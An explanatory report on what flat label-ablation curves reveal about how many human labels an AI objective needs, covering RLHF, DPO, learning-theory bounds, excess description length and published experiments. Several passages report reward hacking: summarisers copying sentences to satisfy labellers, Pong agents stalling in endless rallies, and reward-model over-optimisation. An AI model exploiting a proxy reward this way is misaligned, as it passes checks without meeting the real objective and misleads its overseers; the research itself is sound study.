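# What flat label-ablation curves show about how much human input an objective needs

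## What a label-ablation curve measures and what is inferred from it

A label-ablation curve plots a trained AI system's score against the number of human labels used to train it, with everything else held as constant as possible. A human label is one judgement by a person, such as which of two answers is better. In machine learning, "ablation" means removing part of a system to find out what that part contributed. Here that part is the labels, and some of the resulting curves are nearly flat.

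In an invented example, a laboratory trains the same chatbot three times, on 50,000, 5,000 and 500 preference pairs. Each pair is two answers to one question, with a label for the answer a person preferred. The three versions score 71, 70 and 69 on a test of helpfulness. A reader can conclude from these scores only that, with this model, training procedure and test, removing 99 per cent of the labels lowers the score by two points. To judge the broader conclusion that helpfulness as an objective needs little human input, the reader has to know what else goes into the chatbot besides the labels.

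### How labels enter training

A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next fragment of text across a very large body of writing, mostly from the web, without anyone judging its answers. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example of the result. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pretrained Llama 3.1 405B supplies George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with the later training stages, names Bush, gives the dates of both terms and stops. The model had learned the fact before any labels were used, and the later training changed how it presented that fact.

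Those later stages usually start with fine-tuning on demonstrations, where people write good answers to sample prompts and the model trains to reproduce them. Preference pairs come next, where the model produces two answers to a prompt and a person picks one. Lambert says this format is used because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

A reward model turns these choices into numbers. It is typically a language model with an extra output that gives each answer a single score, and it learns the scores through the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. Write *r*(*x*, *A*) for the score of answer *A* to prompt *x*. The probability that a person prefers *A* to *B* is then

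$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of three gives about 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. Training minimises −log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)), averaged over the pairs, which pushes the chosen answer's score above the rejected one's.

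The formula is a convenience. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, says that it does not literally make human values a single number, and that real labels also reflect fatigue, ambiguity, the wording of the instructions and disagreement. The noise can be large. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had people choose the best of four texts. The researchers agreed with one another about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance, and with their hired labellers on the sentiment of a text only 38 per cent of the time. Their summarising models also learned to copy whole sentences from the source, possibly because some labellers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. The labels can therefore differ from the target, which is the rule they are meant to convey.

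In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm shifts the model towards answers that score well. No person need judge anything at this point. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations, 33,000 with human rankings, and 31,000 with no labels at all for the reinforcement learning. The quantity that the algorithm maximises has two terms:

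$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here π is the model being trained, π_ref is the model at the start of the stage, and the KL term measures how far π has moved from π_ref. The constant β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The optimal solution gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(*y*|*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β). If every answer has the same reward, the exponential factor cancels and the solution is π_ref. In theory, then, labels are needed only to specify how the trained model should differ from the starting model.

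Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same objective by a shorter road. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved that relation for the reward, which comes out as β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses differences between answers to one prompt, so the extra term cancels. The training loss for a pair with preferred answer *w* and rejected answer *l* becomes

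$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(l \mid x)}\right).$$

The formula still includes π_ref, although there is no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. If π_ref has already been fine-tuned on thousands of human demonstrations, every point on the curve depends on them, even though the curve counts only preference pairs. The count also omits other human effort, such as writing the labellers' instructions.

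### Running the ablation

Experimenters normally draw nested subsets, so that the 500 pairs are contained in the 5,000, and the 5,000 in the 50,000. Otherwise, a lucky draw of 500 could be mistaken for an effect of quantity. Deciding what to hold fixed is harder. With one pass through the data, fewer labels also means fewer training updates, so the curve mixes the effects of both. Lambert notes that reward models are usually trained for one pass because more passes risk overfitting.

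Whether training sets of different sizes get the same number of passes or the same number of updates can reverse the result. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this on nested sets of worked reasoning. After one pass through 6,400 or 25,600 mathematics solutions, the model Olmo3-7B averaged 10.6 or 13.3 per cent respectively on three reasoning tests, so more data seemed to help slightly. When both sets got 25,600 updates, which meant four passes through the smaller one, the smaller set scored 24.1 per cent and the larger 13.3. On a broader dataset, with 51,200 updates throughout, accuracy stayed between 38.4 and 38.9 per cent for every set from 400 to 3,200 samples, but was 17.2 per cent for 51,200 samples seen once. The curve would therefore look flat if it covered only the small sets, but it slopes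 downwards over the whole range. Other models wrote these demonstrations, so the set sizes do not carry over to human preference pairs, though the sensitivity to the training schedule may well do so.

The remaining precaution is to repeat each training run with different seeds. A seed fixes the random choices in a run, so two runs on identical labels can end with different scores if their seeds differ. Ziegler and colleagues left error bars off their curve because they had no estimate of this variation, which they considered the largest source of variance. In their work on summarising Reddit posts, labellers preferred the model trained on 60,000 labels to the one trained on 15,000 in 79 per cent of cases, but preferred it to the one trained on 30,000 in only 40 per cent. Taken at face value, doubling the labels from 30,000 to 60,000 made the model worse. The researchers attributed the inconsistency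 to noise, and it is hard to say more with a single run per point. A two-point slope like the one in the invented curve could vanish or double with another seed.

A flat average can also hide large changes on individual datasets. *Towards Spec Learning* (2026) describes a method that turns preference pairs into a written specification for a model to follow, and compares the results with DPO-trained models, using another language model as judge. Between 10 and 50 pairs, the average win rate over seven datasets stays between 0.58 and 0.65, and the paper concludes that the method yields "competitive specifications from remarkably few pairs". But on one dataset the win rate rises from 0.43 to 0.66, and on another it falls from 0.91 to 0.27 and then rises to 0.61. The average is flat partly because the datasets move in different directions.

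### Where the curve is flat, and above what

A curve can be flat at a high score or flat near the floor, and these mean different things. Near the floor, extra labels may change nothing because the learner cannot use them. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) gives an example in which GPT-3 models had to remove offensive words from a sentence using written human feedback. The models with about 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters succeeded around 1 per cent of the time, and the 175-billion-parameter model succeeded 38.5 per cent of the time. Varying the amount of feedback for the small models would probably have produced a flat line at 1 per cent, which would not have shown how much feedback the task requires.

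A label-ablation curve can also be flat because the labels are unreliable. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* used small models and people short of time to simulate unreliable supervisors. Fine-tuning on the unreliable demonstrations still helped somewhat, but DPO on the unreliable comparisons did not improve the model further. A curve that varied the number of those comparisons could therefore be flat even with fairly good performance.

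For this reason the curve needs a zero-label baseline, which is the score of the same system and procedure with no human labels. In the invented example, the three published scores would be the same whether this baseline was 30 or 68. If it was 30, the first 500 pairs account for 39 of the 41 points gained, so the labels matter a great deal although few are needed. If it was 68, the first 500 pairs add one point and all 50,000 add three, so the chatbot was nearly as good without any labels.

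Ziegler and colleagues trained models to continue a story in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. Labellers preferred the model trained with 5,000 labels to the untuned model 88 and 86 per cent of the time, respectively, and to a model trained with 20,000 labels 48 and 47 per cent of the time. The researchers concluded that "very little human data is required", and in this case the comparison with the untuned model shows that the labels clearly had an effect. The size of such an effect depends on the baseline, however. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 in 85 per cent of comparisons, but in 71 per cent when GPT-3 was given a prompt with a few worked examples. A better prompt, which is itself a little human input, can therefore provide some of the improvement that seems to come from thousands of labels.

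### From few labels to little human input

The inference is from "few labels suffice" to "the objective needs little human input". A similar argument is offered for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a language model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly selects a manner of answering. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) use the name "data view" for the argument that adaptation must be superficial because a few examples achieve it. Their main example is a 2023 result by Zhou and colleagues, who turned a pretrained model into a strong instruction-follower with 1,000 examples. Critics answer that performance on many tasks levels off only after much more training. Lambert, one of these critics, observes that the low-data substitutes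 for RLHF that appeared after ChatGPT did not replace it.

The most immediate stake is money. *Limited Preference Data?* (2025) describes the cost of human preference data as a heavy bottleneck for reward models, and Lambert says even a small contract with a data vendor costs around $500,000. A team that trusted the invented curve would cancel most of such a contract.

The inference also matters for oversight. As models take on harder work, people judge the results less reliably, and good judgements become scarce. If a few hundred labels are enough to convey an objective, a laboratory can spend its budget on a few hundred careful ones from experts. But if the curve was flat for some other reason, a model trained on those labels would learn only part of the objective, and its scores would not reveal the gap.

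Flat label-ablation curves also bear on how hard human values are to specify. *Alignment By Default* suggests that a system trained purely for prediction may develop a simple internal representation of human values, which labels would then only need to identify. It puts the chance of this at about 70 per cent, and the chance that the whole route leads to an aligned system at about 10 per cent. One reason for the gap is that labels are a proxy for values, and with enough good data a learner might start to model the labelling process instead, in which case more labels could do harm. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* takes GPT-4's behaviour as a sign that identifying human values is a tractable problem, because the model gave sensible answers to ethical questions and followed what people meant over what they literally said. A flat label-ablation curve seems to support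 both essays, provided the test measures the values in question.

### Three explanations

A curve may be flat because the target is simple. A new worker at a recycling depot can learn to put green glass on the left and brown on the right from a handful of bottles, and learns nothing more from the next thousand. If helpfulness were that simple, any competent learner could learn it from 500 pairs. Learning theory has bounds on how many labels are needed to learn a rule of a given complexity.

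The model may also have gotten the information from somewhere other than the labels. An experienced cook may need only two remarks about the salt to cook to a restaurant owner's taste, but that doesn't mean cooking is easy to teach. This report calls it pretraining leakage when the information comes from pretraining, and a data prior when it comes from the unlabelled training inputs or recorded behaviour, for instance because the recordings come from experts. Vergara-Browne and colleagues provide definitions that help distinguish these cases from a simple target. They define the complexity of a task, at a given score, as the length of the shortest program that reaches that score, and its conditional complexity as the shortest length when the program may also use a given pretrained model. School mathematics presumably requires a very long program from scratch but a short one with a language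 model. The difference between the two lengths is the information the model already contains about the task.

The test may also fail to detect the difference, which is called benchmark insensitivity. A driving examiner who tests only in an empty car park will pass both a learner with five lessons and one with fifty, even though the extra lessons taught skills needed at a busy junction.

More than one explanation can be true at once. The hypothetical chatbot could have learned its manners in pretraining and a few simple house rules from the first 500 pairs, but still lack the judgement for rare, awkward cases that only the full 50,000 would have taught. If the test contained no such cases, its scores would still be 71, 70 and 69.

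## What learning theory says a flat curve can and cannot show

The simplest of learning theory's bounds on the number of labels applies to a learner that chooses from a finite list of candidate rules. With preference pairs, each rule is a way of picking the better of two answers to a prompt. One rule on the list is the target, every label agrees with it, and the learner returns some rule that fits all the labels it has received. Suppose the number of labels, *m*, satisfies

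$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the returned rule is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new inputs. Here |*H*| is the number of rules on the candidate list *H*, and ln is the natural logarithm. The experimenter chooses ε, the acceptable error rate, and δ, the acceptable chance of drawing an unrepresentative set of labels.

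Lecture notes from Princeton University derive the formula as follows. A rule with an error rate above ε agrees with one randomly drawn label with probability below 1 − ε. It agrees with all *m* labels with probability below (1 − ε)^*m*, which is at most e^(−ε*m*). The list holds at most |*H*| such rules, so the chance that any of them fits every label is at most |*H*|e^(−ε*m*). Requiring this bound to be at most δ and solving for *m* gives the formula.

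If ε and δ are both 0.05, 338 labels are enough for 2^20 candidate rules, or about a million. A rule that is wrong on one input in twenty passes 338 tests with a probability of about 3 in 100 million, so the chance that any of a million such rules passes them all is only about 3 per cent. With 16 candidates, 116 labels are enough. The list is 65,536 times shorter, but the number of labels falls by only about two-thirds because it depends on the logarithm of the list's length.

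This version treats all candidates alike, whereas real learners favour some rules over others. To allow for that, give each rule *h* a prior weight *P*(*h*), fixed before any label arrives, with the weights adding up to at most 1. *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound* (2013) describes *P* as the learner's bias on rules. In the first derivation, each rule had an equal share of the permitted failure chance, δ/|*H*|. Now it has the share δ*P*(*h*), and the same steps lead to the Occam bound:

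$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

If all the rules weigh the same, *P*(*h*) is 1/|*H*| and the formula reduces to the first one. If the learner always picks the heaviest rule that fits the labels, we can use the target's weight in the formula instead of the chosen rule's, because the chosen rule weighs at least as much as the target.

| Candidate rules | Prior weight on the target | Labels that are enough, noiseless | Labels that are enough, noisy |
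|---|---|---|---|
| 2^20 | 2^−20 | 338 | 3,372 |
| 16 | 1/16 | 116 | 1,154 |
| 2^20 | 1/16 | 116 | 1,154 |
| 2^20 | 2^−40 | 615 | 6,145 |

The last row describes a learner whose prior disfavors the target, so it needs 277 more labels than it would with no preference. The guarantee is weaker but still holds because the prior need not have generated the target, according to *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025).

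The noisy column follows from a bound in McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*. When labels contain mistakes, one disagreement no longer eliminates a rule, and the learner has to compare error rates instead. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule's error rate on new labels exceeds its rate on the training labels by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2m}}.$$

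Keeping this gap within ε replaces the factor 1/ε with 1/(2ε²), which raises it from 20 to 200 when ε is 0.05. Langford's *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (2005) explains that the factors differ because the number of observed errors has lower variance when the true error rate is near zero.

These numbers don't predict where a real curve will flatten. They are sufficient for any target on the list and, as lecture notes from the University of Washington stress, for any distribution of inputs, so a particular case may need fewer. If the million rules agree on nearly everything users ask, the learner can be within 5 per cent of the target with no labels. If each label halves the list of remaining rules, 20 labels single out the target. The guarantee also covers only new inputs from the same source as the labelled ones, so it does not apply in RLHF once the model moves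 towards answers unlike those the labellers compared.

### Why one curve fits two explanations

The second and third rows of the table need the same number of labels for different reasons. One has sixteen candidates, like the recycling depot, where there is little to learn. The other has a million candidates, but one-sixteenth of the weight is already on the right one, as with the experienced cook. The formula depends on the list and the learner's leanings only through *P*(target), so an experimenter who sees either curve level off cannot tell from it which reason applies.

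Changing the target would distinguish the two cases. If the new target is another of the 16 rules, 116 labels are still enough. In the third row, the other million rules share the remaining fifteen-sixteenths of the weight. If they share it equally, learning any one of them takes about 339 labels. An experimenter can run this test by switching to an arbitrary rule that the learner cannot guess from pretraining.

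A single curve does limit how much the labels can have contributed. If the inputs, starting model and random seed are fixed and only the labels vary, training on ten binary labels can produce at most 2^10, or 1,024, different systems. No learner can use those ten labels to tell a million targets apart. If a chatbot acquires a rich set of manners after training on ten preference pairs, it must have had most of the information beforehand or found it in the prompts and answers.

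### Adding the test

So far the quantity of interest has been the quality of the learned rule, but a label-ablation curve plots a test score. Let *q*(*m*) be the quality after *m* labels, for example the fraction of new inputs on which the system follows the target. As a first approximation, write the score as

$$s(m) = a + b\,q(m).$$

The constant *a* is the part of the score that comes from things unrelated to the target, such as fluency, and *b* is how much the score changes as the model learns the target. The difference in score between two points on the curve is *b* times the difference in quality, so when *b* is near zero every curve is flat.

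The invented chatbot's score rose from 69 to 71 between 500 and 50,000 pairs. If *b* = 80, the extra pairs improved *q* by only 0.025, but if *b* = 5, they improved it by 0.4, perhaps from 0.55 to 0.95. In the second case, the laboratory that cancels its labelling contract would lose most of what the chatbot learned from the labels.

Mistakes in the test's own labels are enough to lower *b*. Suppose the test measures agreement with fresh human choices, and a random fraction η of those choices are wrong. A system that follows the target on a fraction *q* of inputs agrees with the labels on η + (1 − 2η)*q* of them, so *b* is 1 − 2η. When η is 0.3, *b* is 0.4, and raising *q* from 0.8 to 0.9 raises measured agreement only from 62 to 66 per cent. When η is 0.5, *b* is zero and agreement is 50 per cent whatever the value of *q*.

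A zero-label baseline far below the rest of the curve shows that the test responds to something over that range, but not that it still responds above it. The straight line is a simplification, and a test may saturate after registering the first half of what there is to learn.

### The shortest program that does the task

A flat curve mixes the target's own complexity with what the learner already has, and conditional task complexity, the measure that Vergara-Browne and colleagues define, is an attempt to separate the two. They describe a task *T* by its possible inputs and outputs, a probability distribution over the inputs, and a function that scores each answer. A program's score is its average over that distribution. If *T_s* means reaching a score of at least *s*, and θ stands for a model's weights, the plain and the conditional complexity are

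$$C(T_s) = \min\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}(P) \ge s\}, \qquad C(T_s \mid \theta) = \min\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}(P_\theta) \ge s\}.$$

Here len(*P*) is the length of program *P* in bits, and *P_θ* is the program with free access to the weights.

A universal prior connects program length to the Occam bound. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) uses this prior, which halves a rule's weight for every extra bit in the shortest program that produces it. A rule that needs a 20-bit program gets about the same weight as one of 2^20 equally weighted candidates. If the program can call a pretrained model, many rules need shorter programs and so get more weight.

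No procedure can compute these shortest lengths in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built actual programs, whose lengths are upper bounds. They did this in three ways:

- A program can contain training examples. The model's own predictions compress them, so an example that the model finds likely takes few bits. When the program runs, it decompresses the examples, trains the model on them and answers the test questions.
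- It can contain an adapter, a small set of extra weights for the model. At 16 bits per weight, the adapter usually accounts for most of the length.
- It can contain a compressed prompt with a few worked examples and perhaps an explanation of the task, and leave the weights alone.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the pretrained models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent with no adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, brought Olmo3-32B to 72.2 per cent. A 151-kilobyte program, the size of an image from the ImageNet collection, brought it to 78.4 per cent, and much longer programs did not do substantially better. The shortest program includes the script for the prompt-based method, which takes 3,704 bits by itself.

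The 545 bytes count only the finished program, not the search for it, so they don't show that hardly any labels were needed. Every adapter came from training on the full dataset, which for mathematics had 395,000 worked examples. Even a program this short can take many labels to learn one answer at a time. With the universal prior and the tolerances used above, the Occam bound gives roughly 60,000 noiseless labels for a yes-or-no rule whose shortest program has 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes).

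Pretraining raised the best score a program could reach, and post-training, the stages that follow it, shortened the program needed to get near the best score. With randomly initialised weights, the best program for Olmo3-7B reached 1.1 per cent on GSM8K, a mathematics test. With pretrained weights, the best program reached 67.6 per cent but needed about 5 million bits. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought little further gain. The pretrained version of SmolLM3, a smaller model, levelled off on GSM8K only at 6.2 gigabytes. A label-ablation curve that starts from a post-trained model may therefore be flat because earlier training has already done the adaptation. Some of the fall in length may come from the post-training data, which included training material for GSM8K and for the study's instruction-following test.

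The identification problem remains because Vergara-Browne and colleagues can bound *C*(*T_s* | θ) but have no good way to estimate *C*(*T_s*). They therefore cannot measure the difference between the two, which is the information the model supplies. The program for an adapted model could be short because the model already knew the task or because the task is easy. For school mathematics, the failure of the randomly initialised model points strongly to the first explanation, but nobody has an equally clear comparison for helpfulness.

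### What the model takes in from its labels

In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) propose a measure that follows training label by label. In their explanation, Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model and the same inputs, but only Alice has the labels. She sends Bob the first label in a code based on the model's predictions, which takes −log₂ *p* bits if the model gave that label probability *p*. Both then train their copies on that label and go on to the next. At the end Bob has the same trained model as Alice, and the total number of bits she sent is the description length of the labels.

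Part of that total is unpredictable detail that will cost just as much on new examples. Subtracting it leaves the excess description length, or EDL:

$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p_{\theta_{i-1}}(y_i \mid x_i) \;-\; n\,L_{\mathrm{test}}(\theta^*).$$

Here *n* is the number of labels, *y_i* is the label for input *x_i*, and θ_{i−1} is the model just before it trains on that label. *L*_test(θ*) is the average number of bits needed to send a new label using the final model. Suppose Alice needs 1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 bits to send four labels, and the final model would need 0.1 bits for each new one. She sends 2 bits in total, of which 0.4 are residual (0.1 for each of the four labels), so the EDL is 1.6 bits. If the labels are random, the expected EDL is zero.

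Donoway and colleagues use EDL to distinguish elicitation, where training brings out an ability the model already has, from teaching, where the model lacked the ability. In elicitation, EDL per example falls from the start, and total EDL is small relative to the improvement. In teaching, EDL per example may rise before it falls, and total EDL is large.

One of their toy models shows why the value of additional examples might rise. A task consists of *n* separate concepts, and the model needs at least one example of each to generalise. If examples are drawn at random, the average number needed to cover every concept is *n*(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*), as for someone collecting a set of cards from cereal packets. For 50 concepts, that is about 225 examples. Additional examples become more useful as the set nears completion, then mostly repeat concepts the model has already learned. A label-ablation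 curve that began at 500 labels would probably be flat, even though the model had learned every concept from its labels.

Experiments with real models found large differences between the two regimes. According to *Bits That Count*, when a model already has an ability, a few bits in a single example can often unlock a large fraction of its maximum performance. Donoway and colleagues also taught models a skill such as multiplication beforehand, which turned a teaching task into an elicitation task and cut the information needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. The target was the same before and after, so its simplicity cannot explain the drop.

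Without such an intervention, a low EDL is as ambiguous as a flat curve. For an ideal learner that updates its prior by Bayes' rule on noiseless labels, the entire transmission takes at most log₂(1/*P*(target)) bits. This bound is four bits for 16 equally likely rules, and also four bits for a million rules if the target has one-sixteenth of the prior probability. EDL has an advantage over a benchmark score because it uses the probabilities the model gives to new labels, so it can register improvements that leave the score unchanged. EDL also depends on the training algorithm, and the theory so far covers only supervised fine-tuning, so applying it to a curve from RLHF or DPO would need further work.

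### Counting labels in bits

In a count of labels, a click and a written page are equal amounts of human input. A binary preference carries at most one bit, and a choice among four texts, as Ziegler and colleagues asked for, carries at most two. A preference carries a full bit only if the learner considered both outcomes equally likely and the label is reliable. If random mistakes reverse 30 per cent of the labels, the maximum for a binary preference falls to about 0.12 bits, so conveying one bit takes more than eight comparisons.

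Donoway and colleagues write in one passage that a single binary label can provide many bits by eliminating all but one of the candidate rules. A lucky label can do this. If 15 of 16 equally likely rules favour the first answer and one favours the second, a label for the second answer supplies four bits, but the learner can expect that label only one time in sixteen. On average, the label provides about 0.34 bits. Their formal result caps a binary label's contribution to EDL at one bit, which agrees with the ordinary limit.

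A written demonstration can hold far more information than a preference label. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) takes English to contain about one bit per character, so a 2,000-character answer would contain about 2,000 bits. If the invented chatbot began with 13,000 demonstrations of 1,000 characters each, those demonstrations would contain about 13 million bits. Going from 500 to 50,000 preference pairs would then add at most 49,500 bits, less than half a per cent of that amount.

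The gap between kinds of label can be just as wide in practice. *RENEW* (2026) describes tests in small simulated environments, where a model learns to predict what state follows an action. A basic preference-based method needed around a million comparisons to match the error that ordinary training achieved with 1,000 observed transitions. Each transition contains the actual next state, while a comparison shows only which of two guesses is closer to it. A program made these comparisons from the true answers, so human mistakes did not contribute to the difference.

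Counting raw bits can also overstate a demonstration's value, because many of the bits describe wording that is irrelevant to the task. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) argue that a model trained on demonstrations cannot separate the useful features from the rest. In reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward, each sampled answer supplies at most one bit, but that bit is about success at the task. They trained only 13 parameters (208 bits) of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K. Reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy from 76 to 91 per cent, and training on demonstrations raised it to 83.

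The run that produced those 208 bits used about 90,000 automatic right-or-wrong judgements, because it covered 7,500 problems three times with four answers per problem. Also counting one bit per judgement, Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* gives 320,000 bits for a run with about 10,000 problems and 32 answers to each. The number of bits a model needs to store can be hundreds of times smaller than the number of judgements used to find them. Morris and colleagues add that Qwen models may have been trained on similar problems in pretraining, which would reduce the required change.

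### Simple compared with what?

A critic may object that no target is simple in itself, because a program's length depends on the programming language and a rule's weight depends on the prior. In a language with a built-in command for "answer helpfully", the program for helpfulness is one line long, and a pretrained chatbot is close to being such a language. On this view, saying that the target is simple is the same as saying that the learner already knew it.

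The length of the shortest program for a task provably differs between any two general-purpose programming languages by at most a constant, α, roughly the length of a translator from one to the other. If one task needs over 2α bits more than another in the first language, it also needs more in the second. The choice of language hardly matters for very complex tasks, but it can matter a great deal for short programs, because α may be larger than the lengths being compared. Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't count Python libraries toward program length, and they acknowledge that someone could abuse this rule by hiding an entire solution in a library, though they did not do this themselves.

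Another reply is to avoid numerical weights. In the finite-list approach, the analyst makes only a qualitative decision about which rules to consider, which *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) counts as an advantage. But how easy a rule is to learn still depends on the list. Any rule is trivial to learn if it is the only one listed, so the analyst still has to justify the list.

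The objection therefore shows that simplicity is not an absolute property, but targets can still be compared by the length of the program needed to specify them, using an ordinary programming language chosen before seeing the target and without the pretrained model. "Green glass left, brown glass right" is then a short program, and a program that solves 90 per cent of school mathematics problems presumably is not. If a target is simple in this sense, learners with quite different pretraining should all need few labels, whereas if the information came from pretraining, the number should depend heavily on the model. This distinction matters to anyone using the curve to estimate how hard human values are to specify, but a laboratory deciding whether to buy more labels for one chatbot can ignore it if its test is sensitive enough.

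## Experiments that train on fewer human labels

Pretraining cannot explain a flat curve if the learner was never pretrained. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, an influential early study, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots from scratch to run, hop and balance without giving them the reward that defined each task. A person watched two clips of the robot, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. A neural network learned a reward from these choices using the Bradley-Terry formula, and the robot's controller was trained to maximise that reward. The person then compared new clips of the improved controller, and the cycle continued.

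To vary the number of labels, the researchers replaced the person with a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward. They ran eight robotics tasks with 350, 700 and 1,400 comparisons, five times each. With 700, the controllers nearly matched those trained on the true reward. With 1,400, they did slightly better, perhaps because the learned reward was also higher for movements that usually lead to success.

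The natural explanation is that the target was simple. The true rewards were at most quadratic functions of features such as position and velocity, and 700 two-way choices can carry at most 700 bits. The networks started from random weights and learned how to move by practising in the simulator, so the labels only had to convey what to aim for. In the standard versions of these tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls over, so even a learner that sees no reward can pick up that falling matters. Christiano and colleagues replaced those endings with a penalty that the learner had to infer from the comparisons.

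Results varied more across seven Atari games. On BeamRider and Pong, agents trained with 3,300 comparisons from the program did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. On Space Invaders and Breakout, agents did not reach that level with any number of comparisons the researchers tried. The method was much the same for every game, so the difference is presumably due to the games.

The timing of the labels also mattered: agents given the same number of comparisons did poorly if the comparisons all covered behaviour from the beginning of training. On Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which produced endless rallies. An experimenter who kept adding labels of this early behaviour might see a flat curve only because the agent had moved on to situations the labels did not cover.

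### Story styles and summaries

Ziegler and colleagues started from GPT-2, a pretrained language model with 774 million parameters, and found that performance at continuing stories stayed flat from 5,000 to 20,000 labels. Pretraining is a plausible reason. The researchers cite earlier work in which models trained only to predict text learned to classify sentiment from very few labelled examples. Below 5,000 labels the results got worse. The descriptive-style model with 2,500 labels did poorly, although the researchers attributed this to chance in the reinforcement learning.

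A companion experiment seemed to require more labels. The researchers replaced the labellers with a sentiment classifier trained on Amazon reviews, so they could compute the true reward of any text. They report that 20,000 to 60,000 comparisons were enough to optimise this reward nearly as well as with direct access to it. The language model was smaller, at 124 million parameters, and the classifier's scores probably follow a more idiosyncratic rule than the instruction to reward "positive and happy" text, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. The measures also differ, since a person choosing the happier of two short passages may miss a small improvement that an exact score would register.

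The effect of extra labels on summaries was unclear. For news articles, labellers preferred the model trained on 60,000 labels to the one trained on 30,000 in 62 per cent of cases, but preferred it to the one trained on 15,000 in only 47 per cent. Taken alone, the second comparison suggests that a model can learn all there is to learn about summarising news from 15,000 labels.

With 60,000 labels, the models copied whole sentences 71 per cent of the time on Reddit posts and 98 per cent on news. Copying kept the summaries accurate, and the researchers judged 29 of 30 news summaries accurate, compared with 6 of 30 from the untuned model. Yet labellers preferred the first three sentences of the text, copied by a rule that uses no labels, to the model's summaries in 60 per cent of comparisons on news and 55 per cent on Reddit. They also preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones in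 84 per cent of comparisons on news and 96 per cent on Reddit. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the labellers had not been judging the kind of quality that the researchers wanted the model to learn.

If so, the curve may have levelled off because "copy sensibly" is an easy rule to learn. In that case, the curve doesn't show how many labels it takes to teach good summarising, and the model would probably have learned the same shortcut from more labels by the same people.

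### Reward models under optimisation

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) returned to the Reddit task and supervised the labellers more closely. They trained seven reward models, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons, and measured how often each model predicted human choices left out of training. Doubling the data raised this accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling model size raised it by about 1.8.

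Using eight times as many labels therefore raised accuracy by about 3.3 points, which would look nearly flat on most charts. Noise in the test labels accounts for some of that flatness. The researchers agreed with one another on 73 per cent of comparisons, which implies an error rate of about 16 per cent if each of them errs independently and at random. At that error rate, a measured gain of 3.3 points corresponds to about 4.9 points of better agreement with the underlying preference. A small test could also miss the effect, because with 1,000 comparisons, an accuracy near 70 per cent has a standard error of about 1.4 points, which is more than the gain from one doubling.

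Accuracy is also only an intermediate result, since a reward model is used to train another model or select its outputs. Stiennon and colleagues found that light optimisation against their reward model improved the summaries, but stronger optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

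In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how overoptimisation depends on the number of labels. Human labels would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled pairs of answers instead, always marking the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on up to 90,000 of these labels, then optimised against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

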